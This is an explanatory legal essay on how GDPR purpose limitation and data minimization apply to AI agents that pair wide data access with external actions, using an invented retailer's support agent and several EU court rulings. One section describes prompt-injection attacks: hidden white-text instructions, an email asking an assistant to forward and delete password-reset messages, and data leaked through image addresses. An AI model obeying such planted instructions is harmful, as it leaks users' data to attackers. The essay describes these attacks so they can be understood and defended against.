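# Data minimization law and AI agents that combine data access with external actions

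## AI agents, what they combine, and the rules they meet

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps and uses tools to reach a goal. A language model alone takes in and produces text, but in an agent, other software turns that text into actions. The model outputs a proposed step, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. This repeats until the task is complete or someone stops it. The tools may search a mailbox, query a database, send a message or make a payment. Companies run agents in their own operations and now also sell them to the public as personal assistants.

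Many of these tasks involve information about people, so data protection law applies to them. The best-known such law is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Two of its principles bear directly on agents. Purpose limitation requires an organization to collect data about people for specified purposes and not to use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Data minimization requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for those purposes. Regulators and researchers read these principles differently when one agent has both wide access to private data and the power to act on the outside world. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that it had spent recent weeks engaging with global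 technology companies about agents.

### Data, outside text and action in one product

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), describes agents as able to operate without constant human intervention, take in information from their surroundings, plan, remember and act. The actions it lists include sending information, running code, executing contracts and controlling devices. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), this was the first guidance from an EU supervisory authority (a public body that enforces data protection law in its country) to focus mainly on the architecture of agents, not just their outputs. The United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) groups much the same abilities under perception, planning, action, and learning and memory.

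Three things an agent does matter most in combination. It reads private data, such as the email accounts, meeting notes and customer database in the AEPD's examples. It takes in text written by outsiders, such as incoming mail and web pages. It also performs external actions, which are any actions with effects outside the agent itself, from sending a message to changing a record. An agent's capability bundle is the combination of things it can do.

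Companies bundle data access with external actions because an agent saves little work if it can read a complaint but not look up the order, or look up the order but not answer the customer. These bundles also tend to include more access than the job requires. An agent needs credentials to enter a mail account or a company system, and the AEPD notes that some products let the agent view the user's screen and control the cursor, giving it access to everything the user can see and do. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy research on agents, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) observe that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires, so a misdirected agent can reach far more data than the request calls for. Permission that lasts whether or not the current task needs the data is called standing access.

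### An invented retailer

A hypothetical retailer uses a customer-service agent that reads a shared mailbox anyone can write to, queries a database of 200,000 customers with 30 fields each, sends email in the retailer's name, and issues refunds. When a customer writes that her parcel never came, the agent finds her record, checks the order, replies, and refunds her. Her complaint concerns one record, at most 30 of the database's six million entries, but the agent could have opened any of the others.

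The ICO reports that organizations are already integrating agents into customer service, where an agent may consult several customer management systems to check whether a complaint is valid. The ICO also lists refunds among the tasks such agents could automate in future.

### Why the combination is worse than its parts

Suppose two of the retailer's customers share a name and the agent opens the wrong record. If the agent could only read and draft, an employee would have a chance to catch the error before anything was sent. Because it also sends mail and makes payments, one customer receives another's address and order history, and the refund goes to the wrong card. One error can also lead to others. The AEPD describes an agent that queries a database badly, treats the incomplete data it receives as complete and then carries out the wrong tasks. Organizations also deploy agents to reduce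 human involvement, and the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* warns that failures may therefore go unnoticed for longer.

An agent can also cause harm when someone manipulates it. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them. Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that language models are vulnerable because they receive the owner's instructions and an outsider's email as one sequence of text and cannot reliably tell which has authority. In his example, an attacker emails a user's assistant and asks it to forward the user's password reset messages to the attacker and then delete them, which requires no employee to click on anything. The AEPD describes a version in which the attacker writes the instructions in white text on a white background, and the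 agent obeys them while summarizing the message.

Anyone can email the retailer, so an attacker could send what looks like a complaint but contains a hidden instruction for the agent to look up a named customer and email her address to the sender. Every step would use a permission that the retailer deliberately gave the agent.

Willison's trifecta consists of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate outward, and removing each from the retailer's agent shows what it contributes. Without the database, a hijacked agent could still pay out refunds and send embarrassing mail, but it would have little to leak beyond the mailbox. Without an outward channel, it could collect a customer's data but not send it anywhere. Without text from strangers, an attacker could not hijack the agent, though the agent could still confuse two customers with the same name. The outward channel is hard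 to close completely, because an agent can leak data just by loading an image from an attacker's server if the image's address contains the data.

By June 2025, researchers had demonstrated such attacks on products from large companies. Willison's list includes Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitLab's Duo chatbot and GitHub's connector for agents. With the GitHub connector, an attacker could post a public report about a piece of software, and an agent that read it could then copy material from private code repositories into a public proposal. Vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases he collected, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data would leave. Such fixes limited what the agents could do but left their access to data largely unchanged, whereas data minimization law limits the data itself.

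The AEPD concludes that interaction between the weaknesses of an agent's components can multiply their effects, so simply adding them up would be wrong. It also sets out a security rule, the Rule of 2, against combining all three capabilities without supervision.

### The concepts of the GDPR

Article 4 of the regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person (*CHAPTER I*, published by Luxembourg's supervisory authority, the CNPD). This includes the retailer's order histories and an email signed with the sender's name, even if the sender never bought anything.

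Processing is any operation on personal data, and the definition expressly includes consultation, use, combination and disclosure by transmission. When the agent opens a customer's message, matches it to an order and sends a reply, each step is processing, however little data it involves. Data protection law therefore still applies when the agent moves from reading to acting, because sending an email that contains personal data is both an external action and a disclosure.

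The controller is whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing, alone or with others. Here that is the retailer. A processor handles personal data on the controller's behalf. If the retailer rents its agent as a service, the provider will ordinarily be a processor. The agent itself is neither a controller nor a processor. The ICO states that agents are not legal entities and that organizations remain responsible for how they use personal information. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the Dutch authority warned in February 2026 that highly autonomous agents with broad system access bring serious risks, for which the deploying organization remains fully accountable.

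A controller needs a legal basis before it processes personal data. Article 6, in the CNPD's *CHAPTER II*, lists six: the person's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests that the person's own interests and rights do not override. The retailer could probably rely on the contract of sale to process a refund. Special category data, such as a remark about illness in a complaint, need a further justification under Article 9. In the AEPD's view, a controller needs no new legal basis to replace a clerk with an agent that performs the same operations on the same data, but it does need one for any additional processing.

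Purpose limitation comes next, because whether data are necessary depends on what they are used for. Article 5 requires purposes to be "specified, explicit and legitimate". The AEPD adds that using an AI agent is not a purpose in itself. An organization could therefore give "handling complaints about orders" as its purpose, but not "running our assistant".

Data minimization then measures the data against that purpose. According to the regulation's preamble, organizations should process personal data only if they could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means (*The European Union general data protection regulation*, 2025). The AEPD gives the example of an agent checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list. The agent could download and search the list, which would also process every other guest's data, or it could get the same answer by asking the organizer about that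 one employee. The AEPD stresses that the choice depends on how the controller designs the task and instructs whoever performs it, human or machine. The data must also be "adequate" for the purpose, so an agent judging a refund needs to see enough of the order to decide.

The last concept is accountability, which under Article 5(2) means the controller must be able to demonstrate compliance. If an authority asks why the agent can open 200,000 records, the retailer has to give the reasons.

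### Minimizing data and limiting privileges

Data minimization resembles the security engineering principle of least privilege, which means granting a person or program only the permissions a task requires. The AEPD calls least privilege the basic principle for managing agents' identities and privileges, and the ICO describes managing an agent's access to personal information as equivalent to least privilege.

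Least privilege and data minimization largely coincide for access to data, but they differ for actions. Least privilege covers every permission, including permission to pay, delete or send, whereas data minimization limits personal data to what the purpose needs. If the retailer removes the limit on the size of refunds, the agent reads the same data as before, so data minimization is unaffected, but a hijacked agent can do far more damage. Conversely, an agent with narrow, read-only access to a single table can still copy out fields that the complaint does not require. When the ICO describes what deployers can control, it lists the actions an agent may take, such as purchases up to a certain amount, separately from the information it may reach.

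Writers on privacy sometimes merge data minimization with limits on tool privileges. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) counts over-privileged tools among the unsolved problems of data minimization. That makes sense when the excess privilege gives a tool more data than it needs, but a lawyer objecting to a tool's excess power to spend money has to rely on another rule.

### Three answers

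Applied to a bundle like the retailer's, these principles have produced three competing answers:

- The law already forbids such bundles, because no controller can keep an agent with wide access and free action within a defined purpose.
- The law forbids only the access that the agent's purpose does not need, and has no objection to the combination as such.
- The law's concepts do not fit open-ended agents, because nobody can state such an agent's purpose or its data needs in advance.

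There is little support for an outright prohibition. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) comes near it, arguing that policies for reviewing an agent's decisions cannot be enough and that controllers must restrict the scope of the agent's processing by technical means. It also cites a holding that deploying AI without such restrictions breaches the controller's duty. But this argument applies only to agents without limits, so a retailer that built in such limits could still use one agent that combines data access with external actions.

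Regulators mostly favor the reading based on need. The AEPD maintains that when an agent notices a trip in an employee's calendar, compares hotels and buys the tickets, the analysis of purpose and minimization is the same as for an office assistant or a travel agency doing that work. Assistants have always combined access to a diary with the power to spend. The comparison is weaker for security, since an agent might obey instructions hidden in white text and few human assistants would. The AEPD treats the comparison as a starting point, and still requires a controller that brings in an agent to repeat its risk management. The ICO likewise objects to access granted "just because it might be useful in the future", and its *Tech futures* describes connecting an agent to databases its tasks do not need as a sign of poor implementation. However, the ICO presents these views as early thinking,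 not formal regulatory expectations.

Those who doubt that the concepts fit agents point out that people give instructions in ordinary language, without listing the data a task requires. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* describes determining which data a request requires as an open problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that there may be no single original purpose to which an agent's later processing can be tied. That argument concerns the data rules of the AI Act, the EU's separate statute on AI systems, but the same difficulty arises under the GDPR. Some of the organizations and experts the ICO consulted favored giving agents a wider variety of information from the outset, since context helps them perform better.

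Lawmakers have heard a version of this complaint before, from big data enthusiasts who called purpose limitation outdated because machine learning is meant to find patterns nobody anticipated. The EU kept the principle anyway, which *The European Union general data protection regulation* describes as a political choice in favor of privacy. The way people use agents also offers a reply, because companies tend to define their purposes broadly, as "improving services", while an agent's user asks for one particular thing at a time. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* describes this as an opportunity to minimize data to the task the user authorized, which is narrower than the purposes companies define.

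## How specific an agent's purpose must be

A user who asks an agent to book one train ticket has stated a narrower purpose than most companies write down. Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR determines whether that request can count as the purpose for processing personal data. It requires the purpose to be specified, explicit and legitimate, and it also restricts later uses of the data.

*Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) explains both requirements in detail. It was written by the Article 29 Working Party, the EU's independent advisory body on data protection until 2018. The opinion interprets the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the GDPR kept the principle's wording almost unchanged.

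### Stating the purpose

Under the opinion, a purpose is specified if the description is detailed enough to show which processing it does and does not cover. Labels such as "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes" and "future research" usually fail unless the controller adds detail. One plain sentence may be enough in a clear case, and a long legalistic statement can be worse than a short one if it is mostly disclaimers. The controller must specify the purpose by the time it collects the data.

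A purpose is explicit if the controller has stated it so that its staff, its processors, the regulator and the people whose data is processed all understand it the same way. The ICO likewise expects organizations to be clear and open about their reasons for processing personal data. An agent's standing instructions must also agree with the stated purpose. If a privacy notice says the purpose is to handle complaints about orders, but the instructions tell the agent to help customers in any way it can, the notice no longer describes what the agent does.

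The purpose must also be legitimate, which the Article 29 Working Party takes to mean lawful in the broadest sense, including under employment and consumer law.

Stating a purpose badly does not give a controller more freedom to process data. If the stated purpose is missing or does not match reality, the Working Party would infer the actual purpose from the facts and what people could reasonably expect. The regulator may also ban the processing.

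### Checking a later use

The EU's highest court applied the second requirement in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), known as *Digi*. Any operation after collection counts as further processing, but the assessment can stop early:

1. If the later purpose is identical to the original one, the question of compatibility does not arise.
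2. If it differs, but the person has consented to it or a suitable EU or national law provides for it, the controller need not compare the purposes.
3. Otherwise Article 6(4) requires the controller to consider at least five factors: the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and the safeguards.

Under recital 50 of the regulation, the controller needs no separate legal basis for a new purpose that is compatible with the original one. Consent carries more weight under the regulation than it did under the directive, when the Article 29 Working Party thought consent could help compensate for a change of purpose but could not by itself make an incompatible one lawful.

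The Working Party illustrated the range of outcomes with an online shop that delivers a weekly box of vegetables. Using the customer's address and bank details for each delivery and payment is obviously compatible with the original purpose. Using her purchase history to send personalized offers and passing her details to a nearby organic butcher both need analysis, and the conclusions may differ. Using software to secretly give Windows users bigger discounts than Apple users is clearly incompatible.

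*Digi* was a less obvious case. After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but did not delete the copy. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker" showed the company that he could access personal data on around 322,000 people, and the Hungarian authority later fined it 100 million forints, about €248,000.

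Digi had collected the data to conclude and carry out subscription contracts. The court looked for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between that purpose and the testing, and found one because errors in the database could disrupt the service customers had signed up for. Customers could expect Digi to fix such errors. Nothing before the court suggested that the data were sensitive, that the testing had harmed anyone or that safeguards were missing, though the court left the Hungarian court to verify this. Keeping the copy after the tests breached the separate principle of storage limitation, and Digi's explanation that it had overlooked the database did not change that.

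Lawyers can disagree about how many of the factors a controller must satisfy. *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, a note on the case by the law firm Bird & Bird, treats the factors as examples and suggests that meeting even one may be enough. But relying on a single factor looks risky, because the Working Party expected controllers to weigh the relevant factors together and the court touched on all five.

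Agents routinely make copies like Digi's in their memory, in logs and in the data they pass between tools. After *Digi*, a copy that helps deliver the service a customer bought has a good chance of being compatible with the original purpose, but the controller must delete it when it is no longer needed.

### When the agent chooses the steps

In these cases a person decided on the later use, but an agent given a goal divides the work into subtasks itself and may consult a source that nobody named in advance. The law firm Bristows points out that a controller must inform people, settle its legal basis and carry out any impact assessment before it starts processing data, when a controller that delegates the details to an agent does not yet know them. The firm suggests that agents may need limits on what they can do where the controller has had no chance to meet those duties.

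An agent can take an unforeseen step without changing its purpose. The University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds* reports research by law professor Ana Beduschi, who regards agents as tools that may still select methods and the order of tasks. If the retailer's agent checks a parcel on the carrier's website instead of emailing the carrier, only the method has changed. Using the same order history to estimate whether the customer is about to switch to a competitor changes the purpose too, so Article 6(4) applies. Even when only the method changes, the agent must still meet the AEPD's condition that every subtask be necessary.

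An agent can drift from one purpose to another without anyone noticing. Webber warns in *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI* that such drift can change the legal basis, create new duties to inform people and require an impact assessment. One way to contain it, according to the AEPD, is to plan at two levels. For instance, a law firm could set the stages of a court case by hand and let agents work out the details within each stage.

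The duty to inform people is the hardest to reconcile with an agent that picks up new purposes by itself. According to the AEPD, a controller must tell people before using their data for a new purpose. If an agent comes up with a new use partway through a task, those people have not been told. An agent can therefore choose how to carry out a task, but it can lawfully adopt a new purpose only if the controller has foreseen that purpose and done the necessary preparation, including informing people.

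### Is "acting as a personal assistant" a specified purpose?

On a strict reading, "assistant" is not a specific enough purpose, because almost no task clearly falls outside it. Human assistants open letters, arrange medical appointments, buy presents and argue with the tax office. The label doesn't establish whether an agent that finds signs of illness in a user's mail may act on them, so it is little better than "improving users' experience". Without a specific purpose, the later tests cannot be applied, because nobody can measure how far a new use departs from the original purpose or decide which data are necessary for it. The Article 29 Working Party accordingly called purpose specification a prerequisite for the other requirements on data quality.

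The same opinion can also support the permissive reading. The Working Party let the degree of detail vary with the context, accepted that one overall purpose can cover related operations, and thought that a purpose is sometimes clear from custom without much text. A user who signs up for an assistant has asked for the service and has a fair idea of what assistants do. The AEPD's comparison between a travel-booking agent and an office assistant also favors this reading, since an employer does not treat every errand as a separate purpose.

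The Working Party warned controllers against naming one broad purpose to justify uses only remotely related to it. It also wanted each separate purpose described in enough detail to judge whether the collection was lawful. Custom is a weaker guide for agents than for human assistants, because an agent can search ten years of mail in the time a person takes to open one letter, and users may not expect such a search.

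The strict reading is right that a bare label is not specific enough, but a broad service can still be described properly, as the permissive reading holds. "Sorting your mail, keeping your calendar and booking the travel you ask for" is a broad purpose, but it clearly excludes building a health profile or selling advertising. Each request then narrows the purpose further for that task.

A user's request cannot always supply the purpose, however, because the Court of Justice of the European Union requires a controller to identify its purposes no later than when it collects the data. When an agent asks a hotel for a booking confirmation, the request comes before the collection and can supply the purpose. For a company database filled years ago, the controller had to identify the purpose back then and must compare today's request with that purpose.

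### Replacing a clerk with an agent

The AEPD treats agents as means, so it holds that using an agent is not a purpose in itself. This reasoning can also help the controller, because changing the tool need not change the purpose.

In the AEPD's travel example, the processing stays the same if the organization already has interfaces to the services its employee used to consult by hand. Processing may even decrease, because the travel websites can no longer use cookies to profile the employee.

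Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) takes a more cautious view of the same guidance, concluding that adding an agent will often be a genuine change in processing. The two views are compatible because the AEPD's example assumes that the agent performs the same operations on the same data, and many agents do not. The AEPD lists what an agent may add: more companies handling the data, more categories of data, data about more people, more places where data are kept, and new purposes. A company that wants to rely on the comparison has to make it for each operation.

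The comparison between an agent and a human clerk fails most often on memory. The GDPR covers automated processing and organized files, so it doesn't apply to what a clerk happens to remember about last week's customers. It does apply when an agent saves the same details for later, because the agent is then storing personal data.

### Memory carried from one task to the next

The AEPD distinguishes information that serves the whole organization from information about one processing activity, one case within it or one user. A company can put everything in a single repository and let the agent decide what to use, or keep separate stores. The AEPD wants companies to separate at least the information for each processing activity, so that when a task calls for a password, the agent cannot access one the user gave for another purpose.

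When an agent's tasks share a memory, data saved for one purpose can be used for another without anyone deciding that it should be. Suppose a customer mentions that she was in the hospital when her parcel arrived, and the retailer's agent saves the remark. Weeks later, while drafting a promotional email, the agent retrieves the remark because it seems relevant. The new purpose is marketing, the data concern her health, and she would hardly expect this use. This reuse should therefore fail the Article 6(4) test, and using health data would also need a justification under Article 9.

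Reuse within the same purpose is harder to judge. The AEPD considers a customer service agent that stores past complaints to answer future ones better. The purpose stays close to the original, so the compatibility test rules out little. The AEPD instead asks whether the agent needs personal data about past customers at all, and on what basis it processes that data each time it serves someone else. The agent may only need the procedure it learned, such as "refund if the carrier has not scanned the parcel for ten days", which contains no personal data.

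Companies can also learn from past cases through statistics. Article 5(1)(b) treats further processing for statistical purposes as compatible if the controller applies the required safeguards. The Article 29 Working Party called for "functional separation", which means not using the statistical data to make decisions about the individuals concerned. Under those conditions, the retailer could count lost parcels by carrier but could not use the same analysis to flag particular customers as troublesome.

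Like an agent's memory, its logs retain data, and they are easy to overlook. If one language model serves several processing activities, its logs may collect prompts from all of them, and someone may later want to use those logs to adjust the model. The AEPD advises that such a shared component record the origin and type of requests but not their content, and that each activity keep its own log. A controller that keeps a memory or log after its purpose has ended is in the same position as Digi, and, as in that case, forgetting to delete it is no excuse.

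### Are agents and the law fundamentally mismatched?

Some lawyers think controls like these come too late to save the principle. Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen argue in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, September 2026) that consent and purpose limitation become "functionally obsolete" when nobody can determine an agent's intent in advance. An earlier version, *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws* (National Law Review, August 2026), gives two main reasons.

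A conventional web scraper collects the fields its programmer listed, but an AI agent has no fixed path. An agent told to "map regional market sentiment" decides which sites and forums to search, so the controller cannot know beforehand whether it will collect personal data. Any purpose the controller declares in advance may therefore not match the processing that actually takes place.

Agents also constantly put data to new uses. An agent with access to a fitness tracker might start by counting steps and later infer burnout or a heart condition. On this account, the agent cannot stop mid-reasoning to carry out an Article 6(4) assessment.

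The fitness tracker example only weakly supports the article's conclusion. Inferring heart disease from step counts involves sensitive data, an unexpected use and possibly serious consequences, and the compatibility test exists to stop that kind of reuse. The article concedes that the inference may be unauthorized further processing. If an agent cannot be kept from making such inferences, the law may well require the controller not to deploy it in that form. That would be a burden on the controller, but it would not make the rule meaningless.

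Whether an agent can pause depends largely on its design. The AEPD recommends checkpoints at which a person must approve a step, for example when an agent enters a system outside its scope or is about to take an irreversible action. The controller can also assess foreseeable uses before deployment and have the agent refuse or refer the rest, so it does not have to make every assessment during the run.

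Other replies also attribute the problem to how organizations apply the law. According to the University of Exeter, Beduschi argues that agents do not make the GDPR obsolete but do require ongoing oversight that can recalibrate or stop them. IAPP's *Engineering GDPR compliance in the age of agentic AI* also argues that the principles still hold, but that agents expose weaknesses in compliance routines. *From Rights to Runtime* argues that agents need enforceable controls, not a new theory of privacy. Its proposals include memory that users can see and a gate that checks data against the purpose before the agent sends them out.

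According to the National Law Review article, supporters of the existing law also offer a simpler defense, which is that the controller can declare a broad operational objective at the outset. This conflicts with the Working Party's objection to vague labels. The article also reports skeptics' response that many platforms have already revised their privacy policies to reuse customers' data for AI training by default.

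The mismatch argument is stronger for the web crawler. A company can state why it wants to know about market sentiment, but it cannot tell people in advance that an agent will read their forum posts if it does not know which forums the agent will choose. An inference inside a model may also leave no trace an auditor could find. Still, the article's remedies include compliance controls that operate while the agent runs, much like those in *From Rights to Runtime*. The two sides therefore disagree less about what to build than about whether building it satisfies existing law or requires a new law.

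### The retailer's agent

The retailer collected its order data to sell and deliver goods. Its agent can do many things with them, and on the Working Party's approach the results would probably be these:

| What the agent does | Relation to the original purpose | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the order, answers the complaint and pays the refund | Part of carrying out the sale | No compatibility problem |
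| Checks for earlier claims of lost parcels before paying | Different, but closely linked to paying refunds correctly | Probably compatible, if customers can have errors corrected |
| Adds a personalized offer to its reply | Marketing that draws on purchase history | Needs an assessment and may fail |
| Sends the customer's details to a partner company | Serves another company's purpose | Needs a stricter assessment; doubtful without consent |
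| Secretly offers smaller refunds to people who rarely complain | Works against the customer in a way she would not expect | Incompatible |

The agent needs much the same permissions for every row, since it reads order records and sends messages or money. Purpose limitation therefore forbids some uses of this combination of data access and external actions, but not the combination itself, and the retailer has to keep the forbidden uses separate from the permitted ones. A written purpose helps if it is concrete, such as "handling complaints about orders, including tracing parcels, replying to customers and issuing refunds or replacements".

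The retailer also has to apply that sentence in the agent's configuration. Webber suggests rules that confine a support agent to contact details and recent transactions related to the request, name the outside services it may call, and specify when a person must step in. Such rules would stop the agent from sending data to a partner, and a filter on outgoing mail could catch the personalized offer. The smaller refunds are harder to detect, because the agent reads a permitted record and makes a permitted payment, and only its reason for choosing the amount is unlawful. Osborne Clarke warns that a company that cannot reconstruct where data went will struggle to justify its compliance with purpose limitation. For refunds, the retailer would also need a record of how the agent chose each amount, or a fixed formula for setting it.

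## How much data an agent may be able to reach

A retailer that has defined its agent's purpose as "handling complaints about orders" still has to decide how much of its customer database the agent can open. Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, but it doesn't mention access rights or software. The EU's highest court has interpreted "necessary" in cases about advertising and train tickets, and Portugal's data protection authority has applied the principle to a hospital where too many people could open patient files.

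### The necessity test

"Adequate" sets the minimum amount of data, and "relevant" rules out data unrelated to the purpose, such as a customer's date of birth when the purpose is to handle a lost parcel. "Limited to what is necessary" sets the maximum. This requirement matters most for an agent with wide access.

The Court of Justice of the European Union regards data minimization as an expression of proportionality, the principle that an interference with someone's rights must go no further than its aim requires. In *Arrêt de la Cour (première chambre)* (2025), it repeated that processing is not necessary if the controller could reasonably achieve the same objective just as effectively by means that intrude less on people's rights. A controller therefore has to compare its processing with the alternatives, but it need not adopt one that is unreasonable or less effective. How well an agent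 performs with less data is thus evidence of whether access to more is necessary.

Five of the six legal bases in Article 6 also require the processing to be necessary, for instance to perform a contract, and the court applies the formula to them. For legitimate interests, the court expects national courts to examine necessity together with data minimization. The sixth basis, consent, has no necessity test under Article 6, but Article 5(1)(c) still limits the data the retailer may use when a customer consents.

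### Three judgments on excessive data

*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21) concerned Facebook terms under which Meta collected data about users from its other services and from their visits to outside websites and apps, and linked it to their Facebook accounts. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited this. According to the EU Court of Justice's press release, reprinted by IEU Monitoring, the authority reasoned that processing data in breach of the GDPR was an abuse of Meta's dominant position in the German market. Meta challenged the ban, and a court in Düsseldorf referred the case to the Court of Justice.

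*CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), from the EU's fundamental rights agency, summarizes the EU Court of Justice's July 2023 ruling on Meta. The court held that a competition authority may find that a company's terms breach the GDPR. Meta could rely on its contract with users only if the processing was "objectively indispensable" to a purpose integral to that contract, so that the main service was impossible without it. It could rely on legitimate interests only if it had told users about them, processed no more data than was strictly necessary, and did not override users' interests. The German court also had to check whether Meta had observed data minimization. The Society for Computers and Law reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, saw the ruling as agreeing with its own position on contracts.

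An agent connected to a mailbox, a customer database and a calendar can combine data in a similar way, but on request rather than continuously. After this judgment, a company cannot justify combining the data just by showing that it lawfully holds each source. The court also held that linking data counts as processing special category data if it can reveal such information. If an agent matches a complaint with a purchase history and the result reveals an illness, the stricter rules of Article 9 may apply even though nobody asked about health.

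In *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21), the Austrian privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems challenged how Meta used such data for advertising. He had received advertisements aimed at gay people, although he had never shared information about his sexuality on the platform, according to the BBC's *Meta must limit data for personalised ads*. Meta had recorded his visits to other websites through small tools embedded in them, according to the Swiss law site datenrecht.ch. Some of those sites belonged to political parties or addressed a gay audience.

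In October 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* that data minimization prevents a company from pooling and analyzing everything it has obtained about a person to target advertising without a time limit or any distinction between kinds of data. The court left the Austrian court to assess how long Meta could justify keeping the data, but considered unlimited storage disproportionate. It also held that Schrems's public remark about his sexual orientation, made at a panel discussion, did not authorize Meta to process other data about it. By the same reasoning, an agent that finds a customer's public post about her illness could not then search her orders for further signs of it.

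According to datenrecht.ch, the judgment prohibits such processing outright, so the controller cannot argue that its interests outweigh the user's. That reading is fair for Meta, which used everything, for an unlimited time, to sell advertising. An agent that can read every field about every customer indefinitely also lacks limits, but it serves a different purpose, and a customer who wants a refund benefits from its work. The case is therefore better authority against undifferentiated access than against wide access that a company has thought through.

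*Mousse* (C-394/23) involved far less data. The French rail company SNCF Connect required everyone who bought a ticket online to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". The association Mousse complained to the French data protection authority, which rejected the complaint in 2021 because addressing customers this way was common practice. Mousse appealed, and France's highest administrative court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to the Court of Justice's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), titles were not indispensable to a transport contract, because the company could use a generic form of address, "a workable and less intrusive solution".

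Three further points in the full judgment matter for agents. A company that relies on a contract cannot justify processing merely because the contract mentions it or because it is useful. If a contract covers several services that can be provided independently, each needs its own assessment. SNCF Connect also argued that it needed to know customers' gender for night trains, which have carriages reserved for women or men, and for assistance to disabled passengers. The court replied that this could justify asking those passengers, but not everyone else.

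That last point comes closest to the retailer's situation. The retailer needs a customer's record when she asks for a refund, much as the railway needed a passenger's gender when he booked a night train, and neither needs this information about all customers at all times. But none of the three judgments concerned a record that a system could have opened and never did. SNCF Connect had collected the titles, and Meta had combined the browsing data.

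### Access that nobody uses

Suppose the retailer's agent can open 200,000 customer records and opens 3,500 of them in its first week. Whether the retailer has broken the law over the 196,500 records the agent didn't open depends partly on what counts as processing.

Article 4 defines processing as an operation performed on personal data, and permission to open a record is not obviously an operation. The retailer could add that it lawfully stores the records anyway, to deliver goods and keep accounts, and that nothing happens to them until the agent opens them.

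This defense has weaknesses. Storage is processing, so the retailer is already processing all 200,000 records and must justify how it does so. The definition of processing also covers "making available", alongside transmission and dissemination. If an outside provider runs the agent, opening the database to that provider looks like making the data available. This second objection is weaker if the retailer runs everything on its own computers, because nobody else receives the data.

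The technical design sometimes determines whether a company has processed data that its agent never retrieves. One agent may query a live database and get back a single record, while another may search an index that the company built beforehand by copying its documents and splitting them into passages. Building that index is an operation on every document in it, so the company has processed all of them, whether or not the agent retrieves them.

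For the remaining cases, Article 25(2) offers a firmer basis than the definition. It requires the controller to take measures to ensure that, by default, it processes only the data necessary for each specific purpose. The duty covers the amount of data collected, the extent of the processing, the storage period and the data's accessibility. According to datenrecht.ch, the court relied on this provision in *Schrems* and expressly mentioned accessibility. Because the duty concerns how the controller sets up its systems, a controller can breach it before the agent opens any records.

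The same paragraph goes on to require that personal data not become accessible by default to an indefinite number of natural persons. That sentence begins with "in particular", so it gives an example and does not limit the rule to access by people, though a deployer could object that the drafters had people in mind because the example fits a social media profile better than a company's internal software. A better objection is that the retailer's database software can also reach all six million fields, and nobody calls that excessive. But database software returns what someone asks for. An agent is more like an employee with a login, because it decides what to look up, and a stranger's email may influence that decision.

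Data protection authorities have already considered how much data employees' logins should reach. In 2018 Portugal's authority fined the Barreiro Montijo hospital €400,000. The hospital had 985 active accounts with a doctor's access rights but only 296 doctors, and doctors could open any patient's file whatever their specialty. The authority imposed €150,000 of the fine for breaching data minimization, because too many users had indiscriminate access to patient data, and the rest for failures of confidentiality and security. The hospital argued that the health ministry had supplied the system, but the authority held the hospital responsible. A company that accepts the permissions its agent's vendor has preset would be in a similar position.

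The decision on HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague, gives less support because employees had misused their access. In 2019 the Dutch authority fined the hospital €460,000, which a court later reduced to €350,000, after dozens of employees looked at a well-known patient's file without good reason. The authority also relied on the separate duty of security, since the hospital lacked two-factor authentication and did not check its access logs often enough.

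Barreiro is therefore the closer precedent, and it treats excessive access as a breach of data minimization in itself. But it is a single national decision about medical files, and the surplus of accounts in that case would have been hard to defend anywhere. An authority might be more lenient about access to order histories.

Granting an agent access that it never uses can therefore break the law, but only if the access exceeds what the purpose needs. Whether the agent uses the data is a poor measure of that need. The retailer cannot know which customers will complain, so it may have good reason to give the agent access to records that the agent never opens. An agent may also read a customer's date of birth every day without needing it.

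### What the UK and Spanish regulators expect

The ICO's report on agents, which the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy dates to January 2026, addresses access more directly than the court has. The UK kept the wording of Article 5(1)(c) when it left the EU, although the three judgments do not bind its courts. According to the ICO, once an organization has defined a purpose, it can establish the type and volume of information it needs. It must then have a justifiable reason, beyond possible future usefulness, for the agent both to access the information and to use it. Since the report lists access separately from use, a deployer could not justify the access to the ICO by showing that the agent did not use most of the data.

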